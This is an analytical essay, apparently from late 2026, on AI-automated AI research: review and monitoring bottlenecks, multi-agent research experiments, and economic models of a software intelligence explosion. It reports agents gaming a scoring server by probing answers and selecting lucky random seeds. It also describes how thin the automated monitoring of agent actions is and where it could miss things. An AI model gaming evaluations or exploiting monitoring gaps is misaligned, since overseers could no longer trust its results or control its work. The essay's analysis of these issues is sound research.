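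On 10 November, in an amendment to its share prospectus, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that Anthropic based this on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it has observed in current models. In a system card dated the day before, Anthropic wrote that it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. METR had already reviewed Anthropic's August risk report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July to be low but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning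 threshold by then.

### When output outruns review

Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck. An engineer who spent an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024 would need eight hours a day to read eight times as much with the same care. Skimming, leaving some of the code unread or having a machine read it would avoid the delay, but people would then know less about what is in the code.

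The same problem limits the speed-up. Suppose writing a change takes three quarters of the total time and review takes the other quarter. If AI wrote the code instantly, the whole process would be at most four times as fast, however many agents the company ran. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic says the problem goes beyond code, because its staff now come up with far more ideas, tools and projects than the company can pursue.

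In response, Anthropic has Claude check every proposed change before it enters the codebase. When the company tested this on past changes, it found that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Anthropic describes these as mistakes its expert engineers had missed. Claude may be worse at finding mistakes in code that Claude wrote, because a reviewer with the same or closely related weights is likely to have some of the same blind spots.

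People directly review very little of what the agents do. On Anthropic's platform, an automated monitor checks every action before it takes effect. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August and found that the monitor had blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. This low rate could mean that the agents rarely do anything dangerous, or that the monitor rarely detects it. A second system examines the agents' activity afterwards, partly to find behaviour that develops gradually or across several agents. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person. A small team could read 50 transcripts a week carefully, so the value of human review depends largely on whether the automated stages select the right ones.

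Anthropic built these systems to catch threats, so an agent that spent a week on harmless but pointless research would pass both, and only a person who understood the project would probably notice. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures of how much of the research AI does and whether oversight keeps pace with it.

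The companies can still stop the work, although the effect can be smaller than it looks. On 7 August, after early signs that its new model Astra might have critical cyberattack abilities, OpenAI restricted work on Astra to more secure research environments. In the following week, its reinforcement-learning work used 59% less computing power on Astra-class models and 17% more on other models, an increase that made up for about 85% of the drop. OpenAI thinks its researchers probably moved some training and experiments to models the new rules did not cover.

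## What several copies achieve together on one job

The figures from Anthropic and OpenAI cover whole companies, so they don't show how much more ten copies get done on one job than a single copy would. Researchers and engineers have tested smaller teams on single jobs, mostly with fewer than a hundred agents. The teams did best when agents could work on parts of the job separately and something outside the model could score the result. On other jobs, extra copies often added little, and some teams did worse than one agent.

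### Nine agents on one research problem

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people in a future where they have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a small open model with half a billion weights as the teacher and one with four billion as the student. The main task was to judge which of two chatbot answers is better. The teacher labels the training examples, often wrongly, and the student learns from those labels. A student that copies the labels exactly ends up no better than the teacher. But the larger model may already be able to judge some of the mislabeled examples correctly, and the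 research problem is to find training methods that bring out this ability.

The measure is the "performance gap recovered":

gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (score of a student trained on correct labels − teacher's score)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels would be right 80% of the time, a method that gets the student to 75% scores 0.75, because it closes three quarters of the gap. A score of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

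Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and their best result was 0.23. The nine agents then reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours. Tokens and model training cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

This comparison is between a team of agents and two people, not between nine copies and one. Wen and colleagues don't report results for a single agent working alone for the same 800 hours, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the number of copies and how much from Claude's skill at this kind of problem. Some of it probably came from keeping only the best result. Five of the agents' methods that Wen and colleagues describe in detail scored between 0.62 and 0.93, and with that much spread, a larger team will tend to have a better best score even if its members never communicate.

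The agents did exchange findings, though. Each worked in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and posted results to a shared forum and code to a shared store. People had already chosen the problem, built the datasets, kept the correct answers out of the agents' reach, set up the server that returned the scores and supplied working code for the older methods. They had also given each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as trying tools for looking inside the model or thinking about giving some training examples more weight. They did not tell the agents how to organise the work, because in earlier trials a fixed sequence of steps had made the results worse.

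Wen and colleagues ran a second team of nine without different starting points, and those agents soon settled on a few similar ideas, mainly self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. Anthropic puts that team's final score at almost three times the human baseline, so a little under 0.7. With the same model and the same number of copies, giving each agent its own starting point in a sentence or so of instruction raised the final score by roughly 0.3.

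### Whether the method held elsewhere

The agents could submit as many solutions for scoring as they liked, so they could practise on the test. Some worked out the correct answers to the five questions they were least sure of by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score went up. Others trained many versions of a model with different random starting values and kept the one that happened to score best. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that gamed the set-up, but none of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and new ones appeared after they patched the old ones. Capping submissions suppressed the tricks only when the limit was as strict as about ten across hundreds of hours.

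So the 0.97 is less informative than the results when the researchers applied the agents' methods to other problems. The best method scored 0.94 on checking answers to maths questions and 0.47 on checking computer code, which is still about twice the human-tuned methods' score. The second-best scored 0.75 on maths and worsened results on code.

Anthropic then tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using its own production training system. The improvement was half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method in its summary, but Wen and colleagues report that it had scored 0.78, so the top method may never have been tested this way. They suspect they failed to get a clear enough signal from Sonnet 4. They also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were found on, which is a likely result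 of having nine agents optimize one score for 800 hours.

### Ten more problems, with a team for each

A follow-up in August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, dealt with some of these weaknesses. It covered ten known faults in language models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into dropping its safeguards). For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a way to train it out of a small open model. Each attempt got about 30 minutes on one chip.

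Chen and colleagues tested each method on three to five benchmarks and measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed. They combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve on just one of them. The agents never saw the test questions, and another instance of Claude checked their code for cheating before it could run.

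For all ten faults, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had not been told about. The gains carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas covering seven of the faults from 28 safety researchers. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%.

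The human researchers had up to eight hours each and no chance to see a score and try again, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, and they note that picking the highest of many noisy scores inflates the winning score. They also checked whether the training had damaged the models' general abilities, but the check was loose. Ability to follow instructions fell for all ten faults, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, but the methods still passed because the samples were too small to rule out chance.

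Chen and colleagues come closest to measuring what copies gain from talking to each other. When they took away the forum, the share of the gap that the agents closed on sycophancy fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, but each figure comes from a single run. In a separate test of the literature survey the agents started from, the baseline was 29.4% instead of 23.3%, so it varied between the two tests by about as much as the forum seemed to add.

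Another trial was closer to what a developer would want from its own workforce. An agent running Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. The agent tried more than 50 sets of training examples. The best set brought the model to 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The agent had been optimising for this same kind of audit, so the 65% may overstate how well the model behaves.

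### Two pieces of software

Engineering projects produce programs that other people can run. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. The work took two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000. The compiler was 100,000 lines long and could compile Linux for three kinds of processor. Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* (2026) reports that Chris Lattner, known for his work on the LLVM and Clang compilers, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

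No agent was in charge. To claim a job, an agent wrote a small text file into a shared folder, and the others picked different jobs. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests the agents used to check whether they were making progress. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, dividing the work was easy because each agent could work on a different one.

Then the agents moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which was effectively one giant test. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents were no better than one. To get around this, Carlini had GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and left the rest to the new compiler. If the kernel then worked, the fault wasn't in the new compiler's files. This let each agent look for different bugs in different files. A person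 had to find this way of splitting the job, and it depended on already having a working compiler to compare against.

The finished compiler was near the limit of what the model could do, and new features kept breaking old ones. The code it produces is less efficient than code from GCC with all optimisations turned off, and the compiler still relies on GCC for one stage of booting Linux.

The second project was larger. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, moved from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many common memory errors. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. The work ran from 3 to 14 May 2026, and he published his account in July. At the peak, about 64 agents running a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 were translating more than 535,000 lines of code. The project cost about $165,000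 at the prices outside customers pay. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year.

Sumner himself spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then watched the output and changed the agents' instructions when something went wrong. The first problem came after two minutes, when one agent ran a command that set aside everyone's unfinished changes in the folder they shared. Another agent brought changes back, and another ran a command that throws changes away. Sumner banned such commands, split the agents into four groups of 16, and gave each group its own copy of the code. Later, when the translated program produced about 16,000 compiler errors, the agents divided them up by section and worked through them one by one.

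One agent wrote each change and two others reviewed it. The reviewers were also Claude, but they saw only the change, without the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to find fault with it. Bun's test suite, which didn't depend on the language Bun was written in, contained more than a million checks. Sumner merged the new version after every test had passed. It had 19 known regressions (things that used to work and had stopped working), all of which his team has fixed. Claude Code has used the new version since June, and Willison (2026) found signs of it in his own installation.

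Unlike most new software, both projects had a complete standard of correctness before the agents started writing code. The C compiler had GCC and existing test suites to match, and the new version of Bun had to behave like the old one.

### When more agents help and when they hurt

Carlini's trouble with the kernel suggests that the structure of the job matters more than the number of agents. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested this under controlled conditions in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They ran 260 combinations of model, task and team design on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each team got the same total amount of computing as a single agent, so each team member had less computing to use.

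There were four team designs. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs together without comparing them. In centralised teams, an orchestrator handed out the work and checked it. In decentralised teams, the agents debated each other. Hybrid teams had both an orchestrator and some direct discussion. The table gives the share of tasks that a single agent completed and how much better or worse the teams did by comparison.

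| Task | Single agent | Best team reported | Worst team reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks with many tools | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing bugs in software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

Averaged over everything, the teams' effect was almost exactly zero (−0.3%).

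A financial question is easy to divide among agents. One can read the news, another the company's official filings, and a third can look at its operations, and an orchestrator combines their findings. The Minecraft tasks are harder to divide because each step depends on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, puts six blocks in the right places and crafts the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and another to do the crafting, though only the crafting was needed. Their messages used up tokens that the agents needed for thinking. Depending on the design, teams used 58% to 515% more tokens than a single agent.

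Kim and colleagues also found that once a single agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks, adding others tended to worsen results, since there was less left to gain and the overhead of coordination remained. That threshold is rough because it comes from a statistical model that explains only about 37% of the variation in results on unseen data, though the model picked the best design in 87% of new cases.

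In the study, independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, and centralised teams, where an orchestrator can catch mistakes before passing them on, amplified them 4.4 times. These figures estimate how much extra work the agents' failures to coordinate caused along the way, not how many more wrong answers the teams gave. Teams failed at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent. Independent teams succeeded 37% of the time and single agents 46.6%, so the teams' failure rate was 63% rather than 53.4%, or 1.18 times as high. Once Kim and colleagues allowed for coordination overhead, error amplification had no significant effect on performance.

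The teams in this study had at most four agents and used models from 2025. Each team also had to share one agent's token budget, whereas each of the nine weak-to-strong agents had its own. An AI company with idle chips can run a team that wastes half its tokens, but one that is short of chips would do better to give them to a single agent when the job can't be divided.

Wasted effort also grows with the team. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (November 2026) studied agents that build web applications and found that tokens used per agent were lowest with about eight agents. Beyond that, each agent used more tokens, and the total kept rising. The study didn't measure the quality of the applications, so a ninth agent might still be worth the extra tokens. Economic models of research include a similar loss among human researchers, called the parallelisation penalty.

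### Why copies are not independent minds

Coordination takes effort in human teams too, but copies of one model also tend to have the same ideas and probably make many of the same mistakes.

Suppose a reviewer misses 20% of the bugs in a program. If two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, they both miss the same bug only 4% of the time, and ten reviewers together miss almost none. Now suppose half of each reviewer's misses come from a weakness in the weights that all copies share, so no copy can catch those bugs. Two copies together miss about 11% of bugs. A hundred copies still miss 10%, because extra reviewers only help with the other half.

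The key question is how large the shared part is for today's models. The evidence is indirect and mostly concerns ideas. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) cites a study of 4,000 research ideas generated by language models, in which only about 5% were not duplicates. It also cites evidence that models from different companies resemble each other, so mixing models would help less than one might hope. In the August study, 98% of the methods that agents proposed for sycophancy used the same basic technique, and for power seeking the figure was 95%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant literature on each fault, which all the agents had read.

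Having similar ideas does not always hurt a team. The weak-to-strong agents did much better when people pushed them in different directions, but in the August study, teams with more varied ideas did no better than other teams, and starting five agents from five different human ideas didn't help. This is possibly because the August faults already had good known remedies, so it made sense to converge on the standard technique. Variety helps more when the obvious approach is wrong, because a team whose members all think of that approach first will spend its whole budget on it.

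Most of the regressions in Bun's port from Zig to Rust came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, an agent wrote a line that Rust drops from the finished program but Zig would have kept, and the agents reviewing the port missed it. The reviewers did catch many other bugs, including some that would have crashed the program, so a copy that sees the work without the writer's reasoning is a useful check. It seems to help most with errors that come from that reasoning, and can't be expected to help with something the model doesn't know.

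When all the workers are copies of one model, adding copies adds attempts much faster than it adds checks. The checks that worked in these projects mostly came from outside the model: correct labels, GCC, Bun's old tests, and benchmarks the agents had never seen. A developer can also keep the copies from sharing results for a while. Asaria and colleagues cite research in which communities that share every result immediately tend to converge early, sometimes on the wrong answer. This is a reason not to give every team a forum, even though the forum seemed to help on sycophancy.

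Anthropic has also compared teams of agents with individual agents and found that the teams' solutions were more effective but less aligned, so a manager who looked only at effectiveness would choose the teams.

### Research without an answer key

In all the successful cases above, a program could check whether the work was good. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to open-ended research, where someone has to judge whether a question was worth asking and whether the evidence supports the answer. Agents also have nothing to improve against when no benchmark covers a failure.

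The largest attempt at open-ended work is Research City, which Asaria and colleagues built to resemble human science. They argue that a large population of agents will organise itself whether or not anyone plans for it, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, and that it is better to design the organisation. A few hundred agents are lead researchers, and each directs a group of around a hundred when it has a project. In total, about ten thousand agents have done research there. The lead researchers compete for computing power by writing proposals, which three AI judges score. Other agents specialise in trying to refute results. One person sets the budget and writes the calls for proposals but assigns no tasks.

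One group of AI instances, asked only to improve how language models learn in pre-training, reported a way to reach the same quality with about 30% less computing by growing a large model out of a smaller trained one. Groups that had had no contact with one another then tested the claim and did not all reach the same answer. That is healthier than ten thousand copies agreeing, but it leaves the question open, and no outside researchers have reviewed the work. Asaria and colleagues have also not yet compared their design with a planner or an unorganised swarm on the same budget. For that comparison, they plan to have language models score the papers first and people read only those above a threshold.

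## The Forethought model of how a large AI workforce speeds up research

Nobody has measured how much faster ten thousand agents advance AI research than a hundred do, so forecasters rely on economic models. These models estimate how much extra human researchers have sped up progress in various technologies, then assume that AI does the researchers' work. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, used such a model for Forethought to examine what would happen if AI took over all of AI research while the stock of chips stayed the same. They concluded that better software alone could plausibly make progress faster and faster, and that the first AI able to do this work might produce dramatically more advanced AI within months.

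### More copies against harder problems

Eth and Davidson begin with AI that could replace any remote worker in AI research. They expect that by the time this AI exists, the chips used to train it could run many millions of copies. They estimate that a few hundred thousand people worldwide work on AI software, and that most of them don't work on the leading systems.

At first, each AI copy may do less work than a human expert. If the AI has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies do the work of a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson expect the thinking time needed to fall quickly as software improves. Part of the increase in research effort would also come before full automation. Once AI does 95% of the tasks, the human researchers can all work on the other 5%, which then get 20 times as much human attention as before.

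Eth and Davidson estimate that AI software currently doubles in efficiency about every six months, and that the new workforce might cut this to a month or two. Whether progress then speeds up further depends on two opposing effects. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, but each improvement is harder to find than the last.

Forethought illustrates this with chips that can run only one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. The table compares two cases, one where each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before and one where it takes one and a half times as many.

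| Doubling | Researchers | Papers needed (×3 each time) | Months | Papers needed (×1.5 each time) | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4th | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

In both cases, the workforce doubles each time the software does. If the number of papers needed for the next doubling triples each time, the workforce can't keep up and progress slows. If it grows by half, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, and all the doublings together take no more than eight months. Taken literally, the model implies that software would become infinitely good in the eighth month. Physical limits would slow progress before then, though Eth and Davidson see no reason to think those limits lie just above human ability.

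### The condition for acceleration

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, write the same idea as an equation from the economics of growth. S is the level of software. It doubles when the same chips can run twice as many copies, or when the copies improve by an amount that helps research equally. R is research effort. Leaving out the computing power that experiments need, the equation is:

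improvement in S per month = constant × R^λ × S^(1 − β)

The parallelisation penalty is λ (lambda). At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice the progress, and at lower values they make less than twice. β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as software gets better.

Once AI does all the research on fixed hardware, R rises in proportion to S, so S can take its place in the equation. Dividing both sides by S then gives the growth rate:

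growth rate of S = constant × S^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as software improves, while a smaller λ makes growth slow down. Forethought expresses this as a ratio, r = λ/β, and progress accelerates when r is above 1. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4, for example, r is 1.25 and each doubling of software raises the growth rate by about 7%. Increasing β to 0.6 reduces r to 0.83, and each doubling then lowers the growth rate by about 7%.

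r is also the number of times software doubles when the total research effort ever spent on it doubles, so researchers can estimate r from human research. Eth and Davidson work out two cases in which the first doubling takes a month, ignoring the parallelisation penalty. At r = 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year, even though progress is slowing. At r = 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

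### Why faster copies can beat more copies

With λ = 0.5, a hundred times as many copies produce only ten times the effective effort, because 100^0.5 = 10. Making the same copies think a hundred times as fast adds no copies to coordinate, so their effective effort rises a hundredfold unless they have to wait for something slower, such as an experiment.

Davidson and Houlden assume that AI replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able copies that think 30 times as fast, so the total amount of thinking rises 900 times. They take λ to be 0.6. They also assume that thinking is only half of what research needs and that computing power for experiments is the other half, which adds another exponent of 0.5. The two changes then have different effects on the pace of progress:

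- 30 times as many copies: 30^(0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 2.8 times as fast
- 30 times the speed: 30^0.5 ≈ 5.5 times as fast

Together they make progress about 15 times as fast.

Epoch AI estimates that the same rack can run either 11,000 copies of Kimi K2.6 at 35 tokens per second each or 4,000 at 100. With λ = 0.5, the smaller, faster group would do about 1.7 times as much effective research, so a company that wanted the fastest progress would run fewer copies than its hardware allowed.

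Nobody has measured λ for copies of a model. Eth and Davidson expect the penalty to be milder than for people, because a company can duplicate an AI researcher at will and copies can share databases in ways that people can't share memories. But copies tended to propose the same ideas in Anthropic's experiments with small teams, which suggests a harsher penalty. The economist Phil Trammell warned in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), that limits on parallel work could delay a singularity even after AI had automated research.

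### Estimates of r

The evidence for r comes mostly from Epoch AI, which compared how fast algorithms improved to how fast the number of researchers grew. Eth and Davidson added their own rough estimate for algorithms in general.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Training image-recognition systems | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Learning from less data by trial and error | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
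| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Image recognition is the most relevant of these to today's leading AI, and its 90% range is 0.8 to 2.4. The last estimate, which is the weakest, divides a typical improvement of 28% a year by the roughly 7% annual growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

Eth and Davidson put r at about 1 to 4 after allowing for gains that these studies miss, such as better fine-tuning and models with new abilities. They then lower this to roughly 0.5 to 2 because researchers' supply of chips grew enormously over the years these estimates cover, whereas the model holds hardware fixed.

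Davidson and Houlden make the adjustments one at a time. They start from the 1.4 for image recognition and double it because more efficient training also produces abler models. Better post-training raises it to about 4. Slower growth in computing power for experiments lowers it to 3, and the lack of ever-larger hardware to invent new algorithms for lowers it to 1.7. Finally, they subtract 0.5 because software research will probably yield less by 2030. That leaves a median of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. (The 1.2 already allows for experiments, so here r is 0.5 × λ/β.)

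The median is close to the starting value because large guesses in opposite directions nearly cancel. If the adjustment for better post-training were 1.2 instead of 1.45, the median would fall to about 0.9 and progress would slow from the start. Davidson and Houlden put the probability of acceleration at about 60%, and even that seems fairly confident for an estimate that depends on such guesses.

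In Forethought's median case, most of the speed-up comes from the initial jump, when AI first takes over the research. Forethought assumes this jump makes software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. One source for this estimate was a survey of five AI researchers, whose answers implied software progress 10 times as fast when they gave a single overall figure and 28 times as fast when they estimated separate sources of speed-up. Progress accelerates only slightly after the jump. At the median values, each doubling of software takes about 3% less time than the last, and Forethought expects r to fall below 1 after a few tenfold improvements in training efficiency.

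Davidson and Houlden assume that software accounts for half of recent AI progress. An eightfold speed-up that lasted a year with no further acceleration would therefore produce four years of total progress. Running their model many times with different inputs, they find about a 60% chance of at least three years of progress in one year and about a 20% chance of at least ten. They call it a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the specific numbers.

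### What fixed hardware does to the speed-up

The most serious objection to the model is that research also needs experiments, and experiments need chips. Economists describe how far one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Suppose research output depends on thinking and on computing power, with equal weights:

output = (½ × compute^e + ½ × thinking^e)^(1/e), where e = (σ − 1)/σ

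At σ = 0.5, e is −1 and this becomes 2 ÷ (1/compute + 1/thinking). If compute stays at 1 and thinking rises from 1 to 1,000, output rises only from 1 to 2 ÷ 1.001, or just under 2, because nearly all of the workforce is waiting for experiments. The table shows output at other values of σ. All figures are for output before the parallelisation penalty.

| Rise in thinking | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.9 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
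|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 7.5 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 times | 1.998 | 17 | 32 | 266 |
| Without limit | 2 | 512 | no ceiling | no ceiling |

If σ is below 1, output has a ceiling no matter how many copies the company runs. But at σ = 0.9, the ceiling is so high that research would speed up a great deal before nearing it. An estimate slightly below 1 would therefore rule out endless acceleration, but not a large speed-up in the next few years.

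Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the condition for each case. If σ is above 1, software progress explodes when λ is larger than β, as in the simple model. If σ is exactly 1, λ times the weight on thinking must be larger than β. Davidson and Houlden assume this case, with a weight of one half. If σ is below 1, progress explodes only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. A constant number of human researchers would then be enough to set off the explosion, which Whitfill and Wu think fairly implausible.

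They tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over those years computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the two can easily replace each other, companies should respond by buying far more computing power per employee, and they did. This gives σ = 2.58, which would mean that research labour can easily make up for scarce chips.

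They then changed one assumption, supposing that researchers need experiments close to the size of the newest models. Those models have grown so quickly that the price of one such experiment has risen faster than wages, even though each calculation costs less. Companies nevertheless spent a growing share of their money on computing, which suggests that they couldn't replace large experiments with more staff. Under this assumption, the estimate of σ is −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

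The choice between these results depends mostly on whether useful experiments have to grow with the models, and there is too little data to tell. Whitfill and Wu have only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. They had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of what each company used for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier-sized experiments the same every year, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. Another estimate for OpenAI in 2024 is that 90% of its research and development computing went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The two estimates may separate training from experiments differently, but the gap between them makes a constant third less credible.

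### Forethought's case against the bottleneck

Eth and Davidson anticipated this objection and point out that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If it became possible to train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher could run experiments of that size. This argument is weaker in Whitfill and Wu's second version, because a more efficient algorithm reduces the compute needed for an experiment and for a full training run by the same factor. A company that uses the savings to train a more capable model can therefore run no more frontier-sized experiments than before.

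The better reply is that researchers may not need experiments of that size. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Still, results from small models don't always carry over, as Anthropic found when it tried one of its agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4.

Eth and Davidson also expect a huge AI workforce to waste fewer experiments. Copies could look for bugs before a run starts, pick the most promising ideas, and watch each run and stop it once the result is clear. They could also move to work that needs few large experiments, such as improving prompts and the tools around the model. It seems plausible that these methods could get several times more out of the same chips. It is harder to see how careful planning could raise that gain to a hundredfold or a thousandfold, which the loop would eventually require if large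 experiments were essential.

Davidson and Houlden argue that software kept improving even though companies could not run many more frontier-sized experiments each year, because the cost of those experiments rose about as fast as computing power. They therefore lower r only from 4 to 3 to account for this limit. But the number of researchers at the leading companies was also doubling or tripling each year. A sudden 900-fold increase in the amount of thinking goes far beyond anything in the historical record.

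Training time is a separate obstacle, since each new generation of AI can take months to train. Algorithmic improvements can shorten training runs, but improvements used this way do less to make the AI more capable. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their model with this trade-off and found that their overall conclusions still held.

### Is the loop sustaining itself yet?

By 2026 there were enough data to ask whether AI research had reached the tipping point. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September, made a rough calculation. Whitfill and Wu are among the nine economists and AI researchers who wrote it, and it calls their earlier results on substitution inconclusive. It defines acceleration as self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up with no growth in human staff or computing power. That requires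 three numbers to multiply to more than 1:

1. how much software efficiency improves when research effort rises,
2. how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and
3. how much more capable AI becomes when software efficiency improves.

Cunningham and colleagues put the first number at 1, because software efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. The third number comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score across many benchmarks. On past trends, tripling efficiency adds about seven points. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points would have to triple research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's whole research effort about 15% more productive.

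They estimate that the actual gain has been at most about 9% per point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made engineers any faster, and Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in the March 2026 poll were accurate, that would be a compound gain of about 9% per point. The true figure is likely to be lower, since human labour is only part of what research needs.

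Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining but was getting stronger. An average over those 16 points can understate the recent rate. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent rate would have been 19% per point, well over the threshold.

The threshold is also uncertain. Forethought took the tripling of efficiency from a 2024 study of pre-training, but also cites a 2026 estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year when all stages of development are included. Using the tenfold figure in the same formula lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the 9%. Research effort has probably grown faster too, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. No company publishes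 what it spends on running AI for research, so outsiders can't tell which correction is larger.

Even a loop that passed the threshold might not stay above it. If AI could improve only some stages of a training run, the other stages would limit the overall speedup (Amdahl's law), as human review does when AI writes code. Progress would surge and then stall until AI could also improve the other stages. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and expect it in work that is easy to check, which is also where small teams of agents have done best. Progress on abilities that are hard to score, such as judging which research questions matter, might not speed up at all.

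*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) covers the stage when people still do some of the research. It distinguishes between software progress that lets a company get more AI work out of the same chips and progress that lets AI take over tasks only people could do before. Its model treats research tasks as complements, so a surplus of one kind of work can't fully make up for a shortage of another. In such a model, more copies of an AI that can't do certain tasks eventually add very little, and the company needs more capable AI. The model leaves out bottlenecks in experiments and training, so it supplements Whitfill and Wu's analysis without rebutting it.

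Fixed hardware could also limit progress because many of the best algorithms seem to have helped only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study that found pre-training algorithms improving by a factor of 2.5 a year at frontier scale and only 1.5 at small scale. If new algorithms keep needing more chips to be useful, an AI workforce could invent ones that it lacks the chips to use. But researchers may have found such algorithms because they expected computing power to keep growing, and they might have found others if they had expected it to stay fixed.

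In reality, hardware would probably keep growing. Better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips, and Cunningham and colleagues show that this can help a feedback loop sustain itself when software improvements alone are not enough. This route is slower because it takes time to earn the money and build the data centres.

### Why the loop needs no escape

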